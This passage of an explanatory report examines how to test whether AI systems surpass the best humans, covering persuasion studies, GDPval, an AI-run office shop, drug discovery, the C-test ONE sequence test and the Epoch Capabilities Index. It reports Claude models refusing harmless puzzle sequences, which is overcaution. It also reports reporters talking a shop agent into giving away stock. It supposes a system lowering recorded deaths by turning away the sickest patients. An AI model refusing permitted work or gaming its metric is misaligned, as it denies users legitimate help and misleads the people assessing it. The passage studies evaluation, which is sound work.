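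These experiments contradict the idea that AI can only match untrained people at persuasion. They leave the actual prediction mostly untested, because none of them had trained persuaders try to talk people into doing themselves serious harm. An ethical experiment cannot do that, but researchers could use moderate stakes, for example by having persuaders try to talk participants into giving up part of a $50 payment, and explain the purpose afterwards.

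Finding the best human persuader is also difficult. Suppose 100 equally good persuaders each hold 20 conversations and have an even chance of success in each. The luckiest will typically succeed 15 or 16 times and appear to be the best, so organisers would have to test the winner again on new listeners. If the true success rates were 50% for the winner and 55% for the AI system, each would need about 1,570 conversations to detect the difference. At ten minutes each, that is about 260 hours for the winner, which is feasible but far more than these studies attempted.

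### Office work and freelance projects

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on producing the documents and files that professionals produce. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's headline figures come from comparisons on the 220 tasks it released publicly.

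| Model | Work rated as good as the professional's, or better |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (September 2025) | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 83.0% |

OpenAI reported all three figures, two of them for its own models, though the blind comparison limits how much a developer can bias the result. Several stronger generations of models have since come out.

Disagreement between judges limits how high a system can score. Two experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed only about 71% of the time. If each expert independently picks the better piece with the same probability, 71% agreement implies that this probability is about 82%. A system that always did better work would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. Counting ties in the model's favour raises this limit somewhat, so a score calculated that way isn't directly comparable with the 82%,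 but a score in the eighties may leave little room to show further improvement.

The system's work is also compared with that of one experienced professional, not the best in the occupation. If a system's work truly beat the best lawyer's 55% of the time, evaluators would need about 780 comparisons to confirm it. At seven hours a task, the test would take that lawyer almost three years of work.

The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, gave a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animations, video games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work in place of the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or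 2.5%. Many of the other attempts were incomplete, included files that would not open or looked amateurish.

Much of the gap between the two tests comes from the type of work. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and mostly require a document, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects require someone to look at a drawing or watch a video and notice what is wrong with it. METR's latest time horizon, about a working week, is longer than most of these projects take, but it was measured on software tasks and is weak evidence of how well models can do animation.

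The 2.5% result is now more than a year old, and current systems should do much better. Even a perfect score would show only that clients would accept all of the work, a standard that a good freelancer already meets. The index can therefore show that AI is below human level, but not that it is above the best human.

### A shop with an AI manager

Suleyman's proposed test, turning $100,000 into $1,000,000, is too expensive and slow to run often. In a much smaller test in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people moved the goods.

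The shop's losses cut its assets from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude found unusual products when customers asked for them. But it turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a staff discount even though almost all its customers were staff. Employees talked it into many of its worst decisions. An unaided optimiser planning delivery routes would not have had that problem, because the task doesn't involve customers asking for discounts.

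Newer models and better software made the shop mostly profitable later that year. Then Andon Labs installed a machine in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters persuaded the AI manager to give away its stock, including a games console. The reporters were looking for weaknesses, like the Go players who learned to beat KataGo, and ordinary trading would not have exposed this one so quickly.

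Each of these shops is a single trial with no human manager for comparison. Suppose similar shops' monthly profits vary with a standard deviation of $500, and an AI manager earns $100 a month more on average than the best human one. Confirming that difference would take about 390 months of trading under each manager, equivalent to each running 33 shops for a year.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which can repeat a year of trading as often as needed. In the second version, a model starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 on average in late 2025, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. The simulation avoids small samples, but its suppliers and customers are software, which may be easier or harder to deal with than people.

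### A drug idea tested on cells

Laboratory science gives slow feedback too, but nobody can talk an experiment into a different result. In 2025 Ali Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse used an AI system called Robin to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The work went through a cycle:

1. Robin read the research literature and suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris.
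2. It proposed drugs that might do this, and people tested a selection of them on cells in the laboratory.
3. Robin analysed the measurements, suggested a follow-up experiment on which genes the cells were using, and proposed more drugs.
4. People tested those too, and one of them, ripasudil, clearly increased the clearing of debris.

Doctors in Japan already prescribed ripasudil for glaucoma, a different eye disease, so Robin had found a possible new use for an existing drug. The experiment supported Robin's reasoning but did not show that ripasudil helps patients, because cells in a dish often respond to drugs that later fail in trials.

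It also does not show that Robin chose better than a specialist would have, since the team did not test a specialist's list alongside Robin's. If 10% of the best specialist's candidates worked in cells and 15% of Robin's did, each side would need to submit about 680 drugs to make the difference clear. Automated laboratories can test that many in cells within weeks. Comparing the two in patients would require a years-long clinical trial for every promising candidate.

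## Tests built to measure above human level

FutureHouse tested ripasudil on cells in a dish to see whether it worked, so it did not need anyone better than Robin at choosing drugs. Most tests, however, depend on people to write questions of the right difficulty and recognise good answers. Both jobs get harder when the system taking the test may be more capable than the people who set it.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

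The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by hand means trying one division after another, but once someone suggests 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer. The person who sets the problem doesn't have to solve it, because they can choose the primes first and multiply them. If the primes are long enough, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second but take years to find them from the product.

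Factoring is an inverse problem, meaning that the solver has to work backwards from a result to whatever produced it. Such problems let people set and mark questions well above their own ability. But factoring is one narrow skill that depends heavily on computing power, and a single clever method could make every question easy. A better test needs varied questions and a way to estimate in advance how hard each one is.

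### How C-test ONE makes its questions

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, introduces a test called C-test ONE, which uses a familiar inverse problem from IQ tests, finding the rule behind a sequence. Its 1998 predecessor used letter series produced by tiny computer programs. The new test uses rules written in English, and AI models do nearly all the work of making the questions:

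1. Gemini 3.6 Flash writes a hidden rule on a given theme, such as chess openings or days of the week.
2. It carries out the rule several times from scratch. If the resulting sequences disagree too often, the rule is too vague and the software discards it.
3. It looks for rival rules that fit the terms shown so far but predict a different next term. The software shows more terms until every rival costs clearly more to describe than the intended rule.
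4. A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, tries to continue the sequence with the help of various hints. The cheapest hint that works provides an estimate of difficulty.
5. The models being tested see only the terms and must supply the next five.

The third step matters because many sequences have more than one reasonable continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so a marker could not fairly reject either answer.

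#### Measuring difficulty in bits

The fourth step relies on Levin complexity, which the mathematician Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. It combines the length of a program with the time the program takes to run:

**Kt = the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ τ**, among all programs that produce the answer

- ℓ is the length of the program in bits.
- τ is the number of steps it runs for.

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a value of 20 + 10 = 30, because 1,024 is 2^10. If a 25-bit program gives the same answer in four steps, its value is 25 + 2 = 27, so the answer's complexity is at most 27.

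The sum reflects how long a blind search would take. There are about a million possible 20-bit programs, so running each for 1,024 steps would take about a billion (2^30) steps. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of steps. The Legg-Hutter score, by contrast, uses a measure of complexity that ignores running time and that no program can compute.

In C-test ONE, the hint takes the place of the program. Its length is measured in bits, and a word adds more bits the lower the probability Qwen3-14B assigns it after reading the sequence. A word with a one-in-eight chance adds three bits. The running time is the number of tokens the model writes while working out the answer.

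One sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". It alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and weekdays, and the 13 terms shown stop just before the fifth taste. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after four tastes. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it included umami and got the next 20 terms right. The hint counts for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the model wrote add 10.2 bits, so the estimated difficulty is 41.8 bits.

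Nobody has to solve the sequence to obtain this number, because Qwen3-14B, which is far weaker than the models being tested, only has to follow a rule or hint it is given.

### What twelve models could solve

The procedure started with 151 rules and ended with 51 certified sequences. Hernández-Orallo gave these to twelve models, the strongest of which were GPT-5.6 Sol and several recent Claude and Gemini models. Each model had three attempts at every sequence. The procedure did not discard any sequence for being solvable by strong models, so the scores avoid the distortion that affects exams built from questions that models failed.

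| Hidden rule | Terms shown | Estimated difficulty | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, tastes and weekdays in turn | 13 | 41.8 bits | 14 of 36 |
| Months spelled backwards, shortened and numbered | 5 | 50.3 bits | 21 of 36 |
| Chemical elements picked by two doubling numbers | 60 | 200.7 bits | 6 of 36 |
| Snooker balls, each with a scrambled number | 60 | 302.9 bits | 0 of 36 |

Across all 51 sequences, the rank correlation between estimated difficulty and the models' success was −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67), where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. This is good evidence that the estimates work.

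It is less clear that the correlation depends on Levin's formula. Leaving the running time out of the formula gives a correlation of −0.78, and counting the characters in the original rule gives −0.68. The character count does worse on the harder half of the sequences, where its correlation for the six strongest models is −0.31, compared with −0.48 for the full measure.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On the curve fitted to its results, its success rate falls to one half at about 160 bits and to one third at 190. The hardest certified sequence is at 380 bits, so the test includes a range, from 190 to 380 bits, in which the best model should mostly fail. That range contains only ten sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, and the 95% interval for its true rate is 3% to 56%.

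Claude models are hard to place in this range because they refused at least once on eight of the ten hardest sequences, and another model then answered in their place. They may have refused because the odd strings looked like attempts to get around their safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not tested, and they might score closer to the maximum than the models that were.

The bits do not literally measure effort, because models recognise likely patterns and do not have to search blindly. A blind search at 200 bits would take 2^200 steps, more than any computer could perform, yet Claude Sonnet 5 solved the sequence of chemical elements on all three attempts. That sequence was also easier than its rating suggests, because its 60 terms contained repeating blocks that a model could copy without finding the rule. The procedure may miss the hint that takes the fewest bits for Qwen3-14B,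 so its estimates of that minimum can be too high but never too low.

The bit values also depend on which small model is used. The sequence of backward months is worth 50 bits with Qwen3-14B and 128 bits with Phi-4-reasoning, a model of similar size. The choice of small model has little effect on how the twelve tested models rank.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no people took the test. The range above 190 bits is beyond the tested models, but a good puzzle solver might be able to reach it given an afternoon.

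### Whether sequences stand for other problems

Much of science consists of finding a short rule that explains past observations and predicts new ones, as an astronomer does when working out a planet's orbit from a list of its positions. Among the ten tested models that also have a general score from Epoch AI, the ranking on this test and the ranking by Epoch AI's score have a correlation of 0.76. This is weak evidence that the test measures more than skill at puzzles, because almost any two tests of reasoning would agree fairly well on a small group that includes both weak and strong models.

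The hardest sequences are a more serious problem. In the snooker ball sequence, the fourth term is "brown 71". The brown ball is worth 4 points and this is the fourth term, so the rule multiplies 4 by 4 to get 16 and squares that to get 256. It then adds the digits to get 13, adds 4 to get 17 and reverses the digits to get 71. If the result were even, the rule would also halve it. These steps destroy most of the information about where the number came from. Seeing 60 terms shortens the description of the rule by only 12 bits out of 303.

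Solving this sequence is more like breaking a code than designing a bridge. Scientists rarely face rules that were hidden on purpose, and they can run another experiment when they are stuck. Whether a system solves all such sequences or none, it could still be an excellent or a poor engineer.

C-test ONE also removes much of what makes a problem open-ended. Each problem includes all the necessary evidence, has exactly one right answer, and has a goal chosen by someone else. Hernández-Orallo describes the test as the first of a series and suggests small games as a next step, with the difficulty of a winning strategy measured in the same way. A score far above the best human's would show superhuman ability at finding hidden rules, but would be weak evidence about planning, judgement or choosing what to work on.

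### Joining many tests into one scale

Another way to get past the ceiling of a single test is to connect easy tests to hard ones. Item response theory, which began in educational testing, can do this even when test-takers have sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses their approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

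**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals it should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose an old exam and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the old exam, so its capability equals that exam's difficulty. Model B scores 90% on the old exam, so it is 22 points above A. B scores only 10% on the new exam, so that exam's difficulty is 22 points above B. If model C scores 50% on the new exam, it is 44 points above A, even though A and C never took the same exam.

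Software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The formula uses capability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. That puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the zero is arbitrary, the score does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

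The index still cannot measure beyond its hardest benchmarks. If every model fails a benchmark, the data cannot show how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If every model gets nearly full marks, the ranking depends on a few stray errors.

### Why the scale has no mark for "every human"

The obvious remedy is to add people to the data as if they were models, but no single order of test difficulty fits both people and many of the models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups, from average people to committees of experts. People get nearly full marks on abstract visual puzzles, but skilled non-specialists score 22% on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models do better on the science questions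 than on the puzzles.

To place everyone on one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then restored those benchmarks and fitted four separate abilities instead. As of late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists at long computer tasks. Experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles, although models have improved since.

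These positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and four of the software's ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on puzzles. The human data may also be poor. *Position* (2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI and found shortcomings in their methods.

Placing the best person on the capability scale is harder than placing a group. Suppose someone scores 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the slope of the puzzle test ARC-AGI. By the formula, their capability is about 19 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but a score of 99.5% would make it about 25 points above. One misread question could therefore change the estimate by a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

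A single score can also understate a specialist's ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and the same would be true of a great mathematician who knew little chemistry.

The problem may be getting worse as models become more specialised. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single general factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. The second group contained only four models, so the decline could be due to chance.

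Ho and colleagues tried to interpret their scale in human terms by relating it to METR's time horizons, and found that capability predicted the horizons well. But a time horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled professional, not whether the best professional could do it better. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* points out that even a model that matches experts on the index has matched them only on the closed-ended tasks in the benchmarks.

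### When people cannot check the answer

Every test so far in this comparison has a known right answer, but a thirty-year energy plan does not. If an AI system's plan were better than any expert's, experts might not be able to tell. The indirect ways to grade such work all have known weaknesses.

Formal proof is the most reliable check where it applies, provided that the formal statement matches what people meant. This condition matters as much for software as for mathematics. For example, someone might ask for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, unless the statement also requires the output to contain the original items. An energy plan cannot be fully checked by formal proof because it has no complete formal statement.

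Evaluators can instead judge a plan by its outcome. This method suits answers beyond their ability because they do not need to understand why a plan worked. But results come slowly and may have other causes. If deaths fall at a hospital that follows an AI system's advice, the reason may be a mild winter. Randomly choosing which hospitals follow the advice would account for the weather, but the system might still lower recorded deaths by turning away the sickest patients. Some plans are also too dangerous to test this way.

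Consistency tests are much faster. If a system gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of failing, a person who knows nothing about the bill can see that at least one figure is wrong. Such tests can expose errors but cannot confirm that an answer is right. In Hernández-Orallo's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 were each right about 31% of the time, but Gemini gave the same answer on all three attempts at every sequence, while Claude did so on only 30% of them.

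Agreement between different models can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave the same wrong continuation of the snooker sequence at least once. An evaluator who didn't know the answer might have taken their agreement as strong evidence that the continuation was correct.

The last method is to have judges compare two answers and pick the better one. Their choices can produce ratings with no maximum, like those in chess. But judges make mistakes even on simple work. In C-test ONE, Gemini 3.6 Flash was given the correct terms to mark against, yet it gave full marks to a wrong answer on one of a model's three attempts and rejected the identical answer on the other two. Such errors were rare, at most 3 in 153 attempts for any model, but they would presumably be more common without an answer key.

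If human judges cannot see a difference in quality between two plans, they will choose each about half the time. The systems that produced the plans will then receive about equal ratings, even if one is much better.
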